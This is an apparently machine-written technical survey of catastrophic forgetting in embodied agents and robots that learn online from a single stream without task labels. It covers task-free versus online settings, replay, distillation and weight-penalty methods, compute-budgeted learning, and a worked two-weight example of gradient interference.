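# Catastrophic Forgetting in Embodied Agents That Learn Online Without Task Labels

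## An agent that learns from a single stream

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on new data greatly reduces its performance on skills it learned earlier. For example, a household robot learns to pick up a dish of food, heat it in the microwave and bring it back. For the next few weeks, its owners only ask it to carry things from room to room, and it keeps learning from that work and gets better at it. When someone then asks it to heat a plate of leftovers, it fails, even though the kitchen hasn't changed, because the weeks of learning from carrying changed the network weights that heating depended on.

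Kim, Seo and Choi (2024), in *Online Continual Learning for Interactive Instruction Following Agents*, describe almost exactly this failure in a simulated house. Their agent learned to heat objects and then to put pairs of objects in place. When they later asked it to heat a mug and set it on the coffee machine, it wandered without recognising the mug. They chose that episode as an illustration, but the averages also suggest forgetting. After learning seven kinds of household job in sequence with no protection against forgetting, the agent succeeded in 9.5% of test episodes in familiar rooms, while an agent that trained on all seven kinds together succeeded in 60.5%. Some of that gap may come from learning the later jobs poorly rather than forgetting the earlier ones.

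### Policies and how they learn

Both robots are embodied agents. An embodied agent perceives through sensors and acts in a physical or simulated world, so its actions affect what it sees next. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, counts simulated agents as embodied too.

The agent learns a policy, which is a function that maps observations, and often an instruction, to actions. Here the function is a neural network with weights $\theta$. In the agent of Kim and colleagues, the policy $\pi_\theta$ takes in a camera image and a written instruction at each moment. It outputs an action, such as "pick up", and, if the action needs one, an object to act on, such as "mug".

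A policy can learn in two main ways. In imitation learning, an expert, either a person or a hand-written program, demonstrates the task. Training then brings the policy's output for each recorded observation $x$ closer to the expert's action $y$ by lowering a loss $\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(x), y)$, as it would for labelled photographs. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts without being shown the correct action. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ at each step, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected total $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Both methods change $\theta$ to fit the current data, so a policy trained either way can forget.

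### How the problem came to light

Psychologists drew attention to catastrophic forgetting in the late 1980s, when they were using small neural networks, then called "connectionist" networks, as models of human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the 17 addition facts that involve a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it knew them all, they taught it the 17 facts that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five training trials on the twos, and to 1% after five more. By 15 trials the network got none of them right.

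People also lose old associations when they learn new ones, but much more slowly. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen put a network through nearly the same procedure, and it again forgot abruptly. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in several multilayer networks. He also found that the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either fell or fluctuated as learning went on. Researchers had known for years that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but McCloskey and Cohen complained that others had treated the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid.

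French traces the root cause to the networks' single set of shared weights, which is also what makes them useful. Sharing gives a robot that has practised heating soup a chance of heating stew, but it also means that practice at carrying boxes can spoil both skills. The general difficulty of keeping a learner sensitive to new input without letting that input radically disrupt it is called the stability–plasticity problem. Either stability or plasticity is easy to achieve alone. Freezing the weights would stop the robot from forgetting how to heat food, but would also stop it from learning to carry anything. A lookup table with a separate entry for every situation would also keep its old entries safe, but it would not help the robot in a situation it had not met.

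The order of the lessons matters as much as their content, and this seems to hold for animals too. French discusses rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They made the second switch no faster than the first. One reasonable interpretation, according to French, is that the 8-second lesson had wiped out the original one. Other rats, which learned both intervals during the same period, could later switch quickly between them.

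### The stream, stated formally

Ordinary machine learning relies on seeing every kind of example repeatedly, so engineers gather a dataset, shuffle it and go through it many times. Parisi and Kanan (2019), in *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots*, point out that the data of an agent in the real world instead change over time, and each moment resembles the one before. The robot's owners decide what it practises this month, and they have no reason to schedule some heating every day just so that it retains the skill.

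A stream is the learner's experience in the order it arrives. *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (2026) defines a data stream as an ordered and potentially infinite sequence that the learner receives one item at a time and never has in full. Retraining from scratch on the whole stream would avoid most forgetting if the learner could store it all. But *When Robots Sleep* (2026) notes that by the time a robot learns a new skill, it may no longer have access to the environments, rewards, demonstrations or trajectories of the old ones. Storage limits and privacy are also obstacles to keeping all the data.

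*Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018) gives the standard formal description of this setting. At each time step $s$, the system receives a few consecutive samples $\{x_k, y_k\}$ from the current distribution $D_t$. The samples are not independent, because those close together in time are similar. The distribution may change from $D_t$ to $D_{t+1}$ at any moment, suddenly or gradually, without notice. The goal is to learn a function $F$, with weights $\theta$, that makes small errors on both past and future samples.

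In one of their experiments, a simulated drone flies through four corridors, A to D, which differ in texture, obstacles and turns. Each $x_k$ is a colour image from the drone's camera, and each $y_k$ is one of three steering directions. A simple program uses a laser range finder to choose the direction with the most open space. The network learns to steer from the image alone, with one update every ten steps. The current corridor's appearance determines $D_t$. Ten steps may show little more than one wall, so even within a corridor each update uses a very narrow sample. Without protection against forgetting, the network's accuracy in the early corridors dropped as it trained in the later ones.

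For the past, the goal amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta), y)\big],$$

the expected loss summed over every distribution so far. (With gradual change there is no clean way to count distributions, so the sum is an idealisation.) In corridor D, however, the drone can compute only the last term, and that only roughly, from the handful of frames in front of it. The frames from A, B and C have gone. Every remedy for forgetting supplies some substitute for the missing terms, whether a few saved examples, a record of which weights mattered, or a copy of the network's earlier outputs.

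This description has changed little since. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same problem, in which the model sees each sample exactly once, and explicitly requires accurate predictions at any point in the stream. A household robot has to meet this requirement because people will ask for hot food when they are hungry, even if the robot is still learning.

### Two independent questions

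This setting differs from ordinary practice in two independent ways. The learner sees each piece of data only once, and it receives no signal marking where one task ends and the next begins.

In online learning, each piece of data arrives once and the learner uses it on or soon after arrival, except for a small stored sample. The learner may update several times on the same data. In a second experiment, on recognising actors in television series, Aljundi and colleagues took two or three gradient steps on each new batch of faces in one version and 10 to 15 in another. They also kept up to 100 difficult examples for reuse. In offline task-based learning, by contrast, the learner can make many shuffled passes over each task's whole dataset before the next task begins.

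A task boundary is the moment when the stream passes from one task to another, whether or not the learner is told. Training is task-free if the learning algorithm is told neither which task the data comes from nor when the task changes. The literature does not always distinguish whether training is task-free from whether it is online. *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a systematic review, lists task-free and online learning as separate categories, though a system can be both. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) more clearly divides online learning into task-based and task-free kinds. Offline learning divides the same way, which gives four combinations.

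Park and colleagues observe that most existing work still assumes many passes over the data and known task boundaries. In *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026), for instance, a robot policy learns ten simulated manipulation tasks one at a time, with 10,000 training steps on each. A training stage can also cover a group of tasks. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulator of household work, has a lifelong-learning test with four set phases, the first containing 65 short tasks and the other three containing 20 longer tasks each.

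Experiments commonly make many passes over the data even when the method uses no task boundaries. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) proposed such a method, Dark Experience Replay, and tested it with 50 passes over each task of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They would have preferred a single pass, but if a network cannot learn even one task properly in the time it has, nobody can tell forgetting from a failure to learn in the first place. The experimenters had to know the boundaries to repeat each task's data, although the method did not use them. A more natural case would be a robot that records its day and trains on the unlabelled recording overnight. *Physical AI* recommends a similar but more cautious procedure for deployed robots, which involves logging experience, updating the policy offline, and checking it on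 both new and existing tasks before putting it to use.

Gradient Episodic Memory, a method that David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato published in 2017, is the standard example of learning in one pass with known task boundaries. As Aljundi and colleagues describe it, the learner gets examples one by one, each with a task identifier. Within a task, the examples are still independent random draws, which makes this stream easier to learn from than a robot's. The equivalent for a household robot is an owner who announces every new kind of job before it starts.

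The drone in the corridors learns without repeated passes over its data or task boundaries. So does the household agent of Kim and colleagues, which sees each new demonstration once, except for a stored sample of 500.

| | Learner receives task boundaries | Learner receives no task boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Many passes over the data** | Ten manipulation tasks in turn, 10,000 steps each | Dark Experience Replay on CIFAR-10 |
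| **One pass over the data** | Gradient Episodic Memory | Drone in four corridors; simulated household agent |

### Why an instruction is not a task label

The household agent's policy receives an instruction, such as "heat the mug", as part of its input $x$, along with the camera image. Its learning is still task-free, because "task-free" describes the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns incoming data into changes of $\theta$. A task-based algorithm gets an extra signal from outside the data, such as "task 3 ends here", and can respond by saving a copy of the network or working out which weights task 3 needed. The algorithm that trains the household agent gets no such signal. It receives an instruction to heat a mug as one more example, with nothing to mark it as the first of a new kind or the last of an old one.

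A stream can have sharp boundaries between tasks and still be task-free, as long as the learner isn't told where they are. Kim and colleagues present their seven kinds of job in separate, non-overlapping blocks but hide the block structure from the learner. The definition also allows an algorithm to detect changes for itself. Aljundi and colleagues watch the training loss for plateaus, while Yuan and colleagues compare incoming images with recent ones. A robot could in principle compare the wording of its instructions in the same way. Unlike labels supplied from outside, these guesses can be late or wrong.

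A method that works without task labels at test time is not necessarily task-free in the sense used here. The policy in *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* gets no task identity during testing, but it is trained on one known task at a time.

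## What changes when task boundaries and repeated passes are removed

Most experiments include advantages that an engineer has when teaching a robot offline, one task at a time. Suppose the robot must learn to heat food and then to carry boxes. The engineer has every heating demonstration before training starts and can shuffle them, so even a small batch covers different kitchens, dishes and stages of the job. The drone's ten consecutive frames lacked this variety. The engineer can also repeat the demonstrations as often as necessary. Besides the 50 passes on CIFAR-10, Buzzega and colleagues made 100 passes over each task of Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs. The robot also starts on carrying only when training on heating has converged, meaning that more practice would help little. In *Gradient-based Editing of Memory Examples for Online Task-free Continual Learning*, Jin,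 Sadhu and colleagues (2020) contrast this kind of training with their own setting, where the model must update on each example as it comes and can't gather a task's examples first.

Once training on heating has finished, the engineer can also save a copy of the network, or record which weights heating needs, before training on carrying changes the network. Task labels also help the robot choose which examples to store. If it can store 500 examples from a stream of 1,000 heating examples and 9,000 carrying examples, labels let it keep 250 of each. Without labels, it can use reservoir sampling, as Buzzega and colleagues do, which gives every example in the stream the same chance of being stored. It would then keep only 50 heating examples on average.

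Image classifiers often get a separate output layer, or "head", for each task. In one of Buzzega and colleagues' tests, a network with no protection against forgetting learned ten kinds of photograph, two at a time. It got about 61% right when it was given the pair each photograph belonged to, and 19.6% when it wasn't. Much of the difference comes from the question being easier with the pair given, since guessing between two kinds gives 50%. Separate heads matter less for many robots, such as the drone, that use the same set of outputs for every task.

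### What each family of methods does at a boundary

Weight penalties discourage changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on. Distillation trains the network to reproduce the outputs of an earlier version of itself. Replay mixes stored examples into later training, and modular methods give each task its own part of the network. All four can use task boundaries, but some depend on them more than others.

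| Family | What it does at a boundary | What fails without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalties (Elastic Weight Consolidation, Synaptic Intelligence, Memory Aware Synapses) | Estimates how much the finished task depends on each weight, then penalises changes to the important ones | No signal shows when to make the estimate, and the last few samples may represent the skill badly |
| Distillation from a saved model (Learning without Forgetting, iCaRL) | Saves the network or its outputs as a reference for later training | The saved version may be half-trained on one skill and may already have lost another |
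| Replay | Divides the memory equally among the tasks so far | Common activities can crowd out rare ones, but replay itself still works |
| Added modules (Progressive Neural Networks, PackNet) | Adds a new network, or reserves some weights, for the next task | No signal shows when to add capacity or, later, which part to use |

Some methods depend on task boundaries more than they appear to. Synaptic Intelligence tracks the importance of each weight throughout training, but Aljundi and colleagues point out that it changes the loss only at the end of a task.

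Distillation doesn't need a saved model if the memory stores the network's outputs with each example, as in Dark Experience Replay. Buzzega and colleagues found that storing outputs while the network was still learning didn't hurt performance. Kim and colleagues object that outputs from early in training may reflect a skill the network has barely learned. The number of passes may explain the disagreement. On the harder photographs, Buzzega and colleagues' network could store outputs late in its 50 or 100 passes, while Kim and colleagues' household agent sees each new demonstration only once.

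Modular methods can also add modules automatically, as CN-DPM does. Jin and colleagues compared CN-DPM with plain replay, giving both the same total storage. On CIFAR-10, replay reached 63.0% and CN-DPM 45.2%, though CN-DPM was slightly ahead on handwritten digits.

Replay methods seem to lose little accuracy when task boundaries are removed. Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, tested nine methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, which they split into 20 tasks. The best method, which combined replay with Learning without Forgetting, used the boundaries but not the task labels and reached a final accuracy of 30.4%. The best method without boundaries reached 29.9%, and the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between runs. Plain replay reached 28.2%.

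Jin and colleagues blurred the task boundaries instead of hiding them. Examples of the next task began to appear halfway through the current one and gradually replaced its examples. Plain replay scored 37.2% on this version of CIFAR-10, against 33.3% with sharp boundaries. On handwritten digits, it scored slightly lower with blurred boundaries. Methods that rely on a clear switch between tasks can fail when the change is gradual, but the network also trains on both tasks together during the overlap.

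### Forgetting, or never having learned

Without repeated passes over the data, a low score may mean that the network forgot or that it never learned. Buzzega and colleagues used repeated passes to avoid this ambiguity.

In *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) isolated the second possibility by removing task changes, so that all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 appeared in random order throughout the stream. A network trained from random weights on a single pass through the stream still averaged less than 10% accuracy. Adding replay and other common techniques raised accuracy towards 20%, and starting from a pretrained network helped much more.

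More passes would help the network learn a new task, but *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) points out that many passes without protection against forgetting also do more damage to what the network learned earlier. A network that has learned very little has little to forget, so it can appear to forget less than a better one.

Four reference runs help distinguish between the two explanations. Sequential fine-tuning makes one pass through the stream in its original order, with no protection against forgetting. Online training on shuffled data also makes one pass, but in random order. Offline joint training makes many passes over the shuffled data. The untrained model is the baseline for no learning, and its score is what guessing would achieve. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) used the three trained runs, and Jin and colleagues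 later reported them for several datasets. The table gives the final accuracies in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model (guessing) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 18.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Online training on shuffled data | 62.2 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| Offline joint training | 76.4 | 42.0 | 37.5 |
| Plain replay on the original stream | 33.3 | 20.1 | 25.9 |

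Fine-tuning and online shuffled training differ only in the order of the data. On CIFAR-10, shuffling adds 44 points, and training for many passes instead of one adds another 14. On CIFAR-100, shuffling adds 15 points and the extra passes add 24. Someone who compared only fine-tuning with many-pass shuffled training would blame forgetting for the whole gap on both datasets, even though most of the gap on CIFAR-100 comes from training for only one pass.

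The same caution applies to the household agent's large gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training. Training the agent in one pass over the same demonstrations in random order would show how much of the gap comes from the order of the jobs.

Plain replay beats online shuffled training on CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet despite the harder order, so shuffled training is not a ceiling. Replay probably does better because replaying stored examples amounts to extra passes over them. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adding replay to the shuffled run. That run reached 35.3% on CIFAR-100, so the task order lowered plain replay's score by about seven points. When they froze both networks and trained a new final layer on all the data, the scores were 45.8% and 44.9%. This suggests that replay had kept nearly all of the useful internal features and that most of the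 loss was in the final layer.

Even the part of the gap that comes from order may not all be forgetting. Wang and colleagues found that a pretrained network's precision on cars fell from 0.95 to almost zero when trucks arrived in a later task. They argue that the network had never learned what distinguishes a car from a truck, because the earlier tasks didn't require it. They also argue that real forgetting would be gradual. This is less convincing, since McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its addition facts within a few trials, but the first argument doesn't depend on it. Similarly, a robot that has only handled mugs may grip anything with a handle the same way, and its failure with its first saucepan would reflect something it had never learned.

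A robot policy that starts from a large pretrained network may be able to perform some of the tasks before training on the stream begins. Experimenters therefore need to test it on the tasks beforehand, so that they don't count skills it already had as learned from the stream.

A robot learning online gets its data once, in the order it arrives, so it can't compensate for a small dataset with more passes or change the order of its tasks, as an engineer training offline can. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) derives upper bounds on the expected forgetting after a single pass. The bounds depend on the amount of data per task, the similarity of the tasks and their order. The proofs assume convex losses, which deep networks don't have, but the trends also appeared in the paper's experiments with neural networks.

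### When data arrive faster than the learner can train

In the settings described so far, the network finishes training on one batch before the next arrives, but a robot's camera keeps recording while the network trains. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the problem as maximizing average reward with a fixed amount of computation per time step. Without such a limit, and with enough storage, the agent could retrain from scratch on its whole history after every step.

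Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, built a test in which data keeps arriving while the model trains. At each step the model predicts the labels of a new batch of images, then receives the correct labels and may train on them. They assumed that plain replay completes exactly one update per step. A method that needs $k$ times as much computation completes one update every $k$ steps, so it misses the $k-1$ batches in between and predicts with old weights until the update is done.

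Older methods that need less computation often beat newer, more elaborate ones in a test that used 39 million photographs in timestamp order. The task was to predict which of 712 regions each photograph came from. Plain replay averaged 20.3% accuracy, and Learning without Forgetting, which needs a third more computation, averaged 18.7%. A method that trains three copies of the network to adjust its learning rate averaged 13.6%. Another, which selects a diverse set of examples to store and needs six times as much computation as plain replay, averaged 9.1%.

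Ghunaim and colleagues tested whether the methods that need more computation lost only because they saw less data. They slowed plain replay down to match each competitor, using the time for extra training steps on the batches it did see, and it still won. They also slowed the stream until every method could use all of it and gave replay the same total computation. In that test, replay beat the diverse-storage method by 17 points.

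The test's main score measures predictions on the next batch, so it rewards adapting to current data and provides only limited evidence about forgetting. A model could score well even if it had forgotten everything it learned from last year's photographs.

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) also measured retention in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*. Their learner could store all past data but had a fixed number of training steps for each portion of the stream. It began with images from 1,000 classes in memory and then received images from another 1,000. They measured forgetting by its accuracy on the first 1,000 classes. The simple baseline trained on batches drawn from memory, with equal numbers of images from each class. Distillation got two-thirds as many steps to offset its extra computation, and elaborate ways of choosing examples got half as many.

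None of the more complicated methods consistently beat the baseline. Distillation came within a point of it on the 2,000-class streams, but reached only 26.4% on a stream of landmark photographs, compared with the baseline's 35.7%. The final gap on landmarks shrank to 3.9 points with four times the computation and grew to 11.4 with 40% of the original budget. Distillation may be reasonable but need more computation than a tight budget allows. However, the baseline had unlimited storage, which a small robot may not have.

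Wang and colleagues express the trade-off in a bound on the learner's expected error. If data arrive at rate $v_s$, the model can train on $v_m$ samples per second, and a task lasts $\Delta_t$ seconds, the model learns from

$$m_t=\min(v_s,v_m)\,\Delta_t$$

samples of that task. A robot that films ten frames a second but can train on four will use 2,400 of the 6,000 frames from a ten-minute job. One term in the bound shrinks as $m_t$ grows, while techniques that fit each sample better usually lower $v_m$. The bound treats samples within a task as independent, however, and consecutive frames are not.

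In *DuoCL*, Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026) set computing budgets so tight that even plain replay can't keep up with the incoming data. If the computer performs $P$ operations per second and batches of $b$ samples arrive at $r$ samples per second, the computation available per batch is $F_{\text{avail}}=Pb/r$. A method that needs $F_{\text{req}}$ operations per batch skips an average of $\max(0,\rho-1)$ batches per update, where $\rho=F_{\text{req}}/F_{\text{avail}}$. At the lowest budget, plain replay trains on one batch in six and the diverse-storage method on one in 36. Between the highest and lowest budgets, replay's accuracy on CLEAR-100, a set of photographs of things whose appearance changes over the years, fell from 73.1% to 52.2%. At the lowest budget, replay was also no longer the best of the older methods on that dataset.

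They also propose a learner, DuoCL, that takes something from every batch. A pretrained network turns a batch of images into features $F$, which it has to compute anyway to make predictions. With the correct labels $Y$, the learner updates two running sums, $G\leftarrow G+F^\top F$ and $C\leftarrow C+F^\top Y$, and periodically calculates the final layer directly as

$$W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}C,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $I$ the identity matrix. As long as the features stay fixed, the sums come out the same in any order, so this layer can't forget through later training. A slower process trains the rest of the network on a sample of recent images and then adjusts the sums to fit the new features. DuoCL scored 84.0% on CLEAR-100 at the highest budget and 83.9% at the lowest.

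DuoCL also retained earlier tasks well. After one pass through CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with a larger pretrained network, it finished at 87.8%, compared with 44.9% for plain replay and 89.5% for offline training. A version that never changed the features reached 85.6%, so most of the gain came from good pretrained features and the running sums. A robot learning from demonstrations could use a similar calculation because the expert's actions serve as labels, but a robot learning from rewards is never shown the correct action.

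Skipping data does less harm when the learner can choose what to skip. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a classifier that updates only on images for which its own predictions disagree enough. On OpenLORIS-Object, a dataset for robot vision, it reached 89.6% accuracy when it updated on 3.3% of the stream, but 52.7% when it updated on 0.5%. This classifier also trained only its final layer, on top of fixed, pretrained features.

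Work on physical robots is less systematic but shows the same conflict between training and acting. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes a robot that has to keep a target in view while it learns to recognise it. The robot could lose the target if its only network stopped to train, so a twin network trains in parallel and passes its weights to the main one when it finishes. However, a second network can be a heavy load for a mobile robot's computer. In *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments* (2025), a robot did learn in real time, from its own experience, which vegetation it could drive through. Without protection against forgetting, its models improved overall but sometimes got worse from one update to the next.

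### Deployments that do have boundaries and pauses

Many robots will never face the full difficulty of this setting. If a company releases a software update that adds dishwashing, its engineers know what the new data are for and when training on them begins and ends. They can shuffle the data, train on them repeatedly, save a copy of the old model and test the old skills before release. *Position* (2026) acknowledges that reinforcement-learning agents typically stop learning after deployment and need retraining later. It argues that they should keep learning instead, because retraining only postpones the problem when the world contains more than any finite period of training can cover. For a robot in a stable warehouse, postponing it until the next update may be adequate.

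The ban on storing or repeating data can also be stricter than real hardware requires. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025), a survey of learning on small devices, calls single-pass learning with no storage an overly strong assumption. According to the survey, the essential constraint is that the device can't control when data and correct labels arrive. Prabhu and colleagues report that storing one large image dataset in the cloud costs about six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. At those prices, it makes more sense to keep the data and economise on training, at least where privacy and the network connection allow it.

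Robots often have natural pauses as well. In *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot attempts a task, then the policy trains while an operator puts the objects back. The next attempt starts only after the training and the reset have both finished, so the robot never acts with a half-updated policy. These pauses give the learner time, but they mark the end of an attempt rather than a task.

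## Why training on recent data overwrites earlier skills

Even if a robot trains only while an operator resets the objects, the training still changes weights that its older skills use. How much an old skill degrades depends on how far the weights move and how sensitive the skill is to movement in that direction.

### The damage from one update

Let $L_A(w)$ be the loss on an old skill A, such as heating food, when the network has weights $w$. Training on a new skill B, such as carrying boxes, moves the weights by a small step $\Delta w$. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the old loss:

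$$\Delta L_A \approx g_A\cdot\Delta w+\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H_A\,\Delta w.$$

The gradient $g_A$ is the slope of the old loss at the current weights. The Hessian $H_A$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives its curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move.

A plain gradient step on B is $\Delta w=-\eta g_B$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the first term equals $-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$. This term is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions, so practising B improves A, but A gets worse when they point in opposing directions. Once the robot has fully learned A, $g_A$ is zero and only the curvature term remains. That term can't be negative at a minimum, so to second order B can no longer help A and may harm it. The curvature term shrinks with the square of the step size, so one small update does very little damage.

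However, the damage builds up over many updates. A hundred equal steps in the same direction move the weights a hundred times as far as one step and do 10,000 times the damage, as long as the expansion holds.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this expansion to bound forgetting by $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Finishing the old task in a flatter region of the loss lowers the bound, as does changing the weights less afterwards. They tried to do both by combining dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, with a decaying learning rate and small batches. On handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, their measure of forgetting was 19.4 when neither of two tasks used these settings and 1.6 when both did. It was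 4.8 when only the first task used them and 12.5 when only the second did.

Forgetting depends on the new task as well as the curvature around the old solution, because training on the new task produces $\Delta w$. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) held the first task fixed and varied the second, and only 12 of 30 second tasks caused forgetting above the chosen threshold. The local expansion also becomes unreliable when the weights move far. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that the bound then guarantees nothing, but still found a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting in networks where this approximation fails.

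Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both terms in small image classifiers, 20 steps into training on a new task. When the network had learned the old task well, the slope term made up 10% to 35% of the two terms' combined size. In a network whose accuracy plateaued at 78%, the slope term's share was 57% when forgetting was slow and 23% when it was fast. A robot that sees each frame once may be closer to this second case, because it may start a new job before mastering the last one. If so, $g_A$ isn't zero, and new practice can help the old skill as well as hurt it.

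### A worked example with two inputs

A model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Its output is $w\cdot x$, its loss is $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$ for a target $y$, and it starts at $w=(1,0)$. For input A, $x_A=(1,0)$, it correctly outputs 1. Input B, $x_B=(0.6,0.8)$, needs an output of −1, but the model outputs 0.6. The error is 1.6 and the gradient is $1.6\,x_B=(0.96,1.28)$, so one step of size 0.5 gives

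$$w=(1,0)-0.5\,(0.96,1.28)=(0.52,-0.64).$$

B's output improves to −0.2, but A's falls from 1 to 0.52. This drop is interference, and its size depends on how much the two inputs overlap. A's output falls by the step size times B's error times the overlap $x_A\cdot x_B$, which is $0.5\times1.6\times0.6=0.48$. If $x_B$ had been $(0,1)$, the overlap would have been zero and A's output would have stayed at 1.

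The first step on B raises A's loss from 0 to 0.115, all of it from the curvature term. The second step is only half as long but adds another 0.144, because $g_A$ is no longer zero. Jin and colleagues use the same quantity, the rise in an old example's loss after one update on new data, to estimate which stored examples the network is likely to forget.

| Training | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
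|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| One step on B | (0.52, −0.64) | 0.52 | −0.2 |
| Two steps on B | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 | −0.6 |
| B until convergence | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| Ten steps on each, alternating | (0.96, −1.89) | 0.96 | −0.94 |
| A solution to both | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The last row shows that the model has enough capacity to get both A and B right with the same weights. Training on B alone doesn't find those weights because it stops as soon as B is right, and the nearest weights that get B right are wrong for A. Alternating between A and B, from the same starting weights and with the same step size, finds weights that work for both.

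Real networks also seem to forget for reasons other than having too few weights. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three kinds of image classifier at different widths, varying the number of weights roughly tenfold. Wider networks performed better on each task, but the percentage drop in accuracy on the first task hardly changed.

Kwapong tested the effect of order by training the same networks on task A then task B, and on B then A. Forgetting correlated closely with the difference in A's loss between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong acknowledges that this result is nearly guaranteed by the setup, because a network ends training near the best weights for the task it learned last.

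### Why a continuous stream makes it worse

A robot's camera may record ten almost identical frames in a second. Almost identical inputs with the same correct action produce almost identical gradients, so successive updates move the weights in nearly the same direction. After $N$ updates, the curvature damage to a skill that started at its minimum is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta w_i\Big)^{\!\top}H_A\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Delta w_j\Big).$$

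If all $N$ updates are equal, the total damage is $N^2$ times the damage from one. If they have the same typical size but point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the total is on average $N$ times the damage from one. For 100 updates, the damage is 10,000 times as large in the first case and 100 times in the second. The real difference is smaller because gradients shrink as the network fits the current frames, as they do in the worked example. But a moving robot soon sees a slightly different view, which produces new errors and more updates in a similar direction.

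Shuffling the data makes successive steps less alike and keeps bringing back old examples. When an update on a carrying example moves the weights away from a good solution for heating, the gradient of the heating loss becomes nonzero again, and the next heating example moves the weights back. A stream that contains only carrying has no heating examples to correct the drift.

Jin and colleagues used photographs drawn independently within each task, so the 44 points that shuffling added on CIFAR-10 mostly measure the effect of missing old classes. A robot faces that problem and also learns from near-identical neighbouring frames, whose effect the experiment mostly leaves out.

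Training on a narrow set of tasks can spoil a robot's behaviour on others, even when the training tasks don't change. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, trained small networks called action editors to correct the actions of a fixed robot policy. The policy alone succeeded in 23.3% of attempts at 18 simulated tasks that no editor trained on. Adding an editor trained on two other tasks reduced this to 1%, although that editor succeeded in 93.5% of attempts at its own two tasks. An editor of the same design trained on 112 tasks raised success on the 18 to 50%. The two-task editor's corrections disrupted what the policy could already do, which differs from forgetting because the editor had never learned the 18 tasks.

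Forgetting also depends on the type of training. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found that large pretrained robot policies forgot little when they learned tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning from their own actions, but much more when they learned from demonstrations. Their explanation is that imitation increases the probability of the demonstrated action even if the policy would almost never have chosen it, which can require a large change to the policy. An agent's own actions can also add to forgetting because they determine what data it gets.

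### Where in the network the damage occurs

The last layer is especially exposed. Many policies that choose among a fixed set of actions give each action $c$ a score $w_c\cdot h$, where $h$ holds the features from the layer below, and convert the scores into probabilities $p_c$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for that action's weights is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_c}=(p_c-y_c)\,h,$$

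where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct action and 0 for every other. If an action never appears in the recent data, its $y_c$ is always 0, so every update subtracts $\eta p_c h$ from its weights. This lowers its score in any scene with similar features. During weeks of carrying, for example, a household robot never has to switch on a microwave, so each frame from the kitchen makes "switch on" a little less likely there. The effect weakens as $p_c$ approaches zero, but it doesn't reverse until the action appears again.

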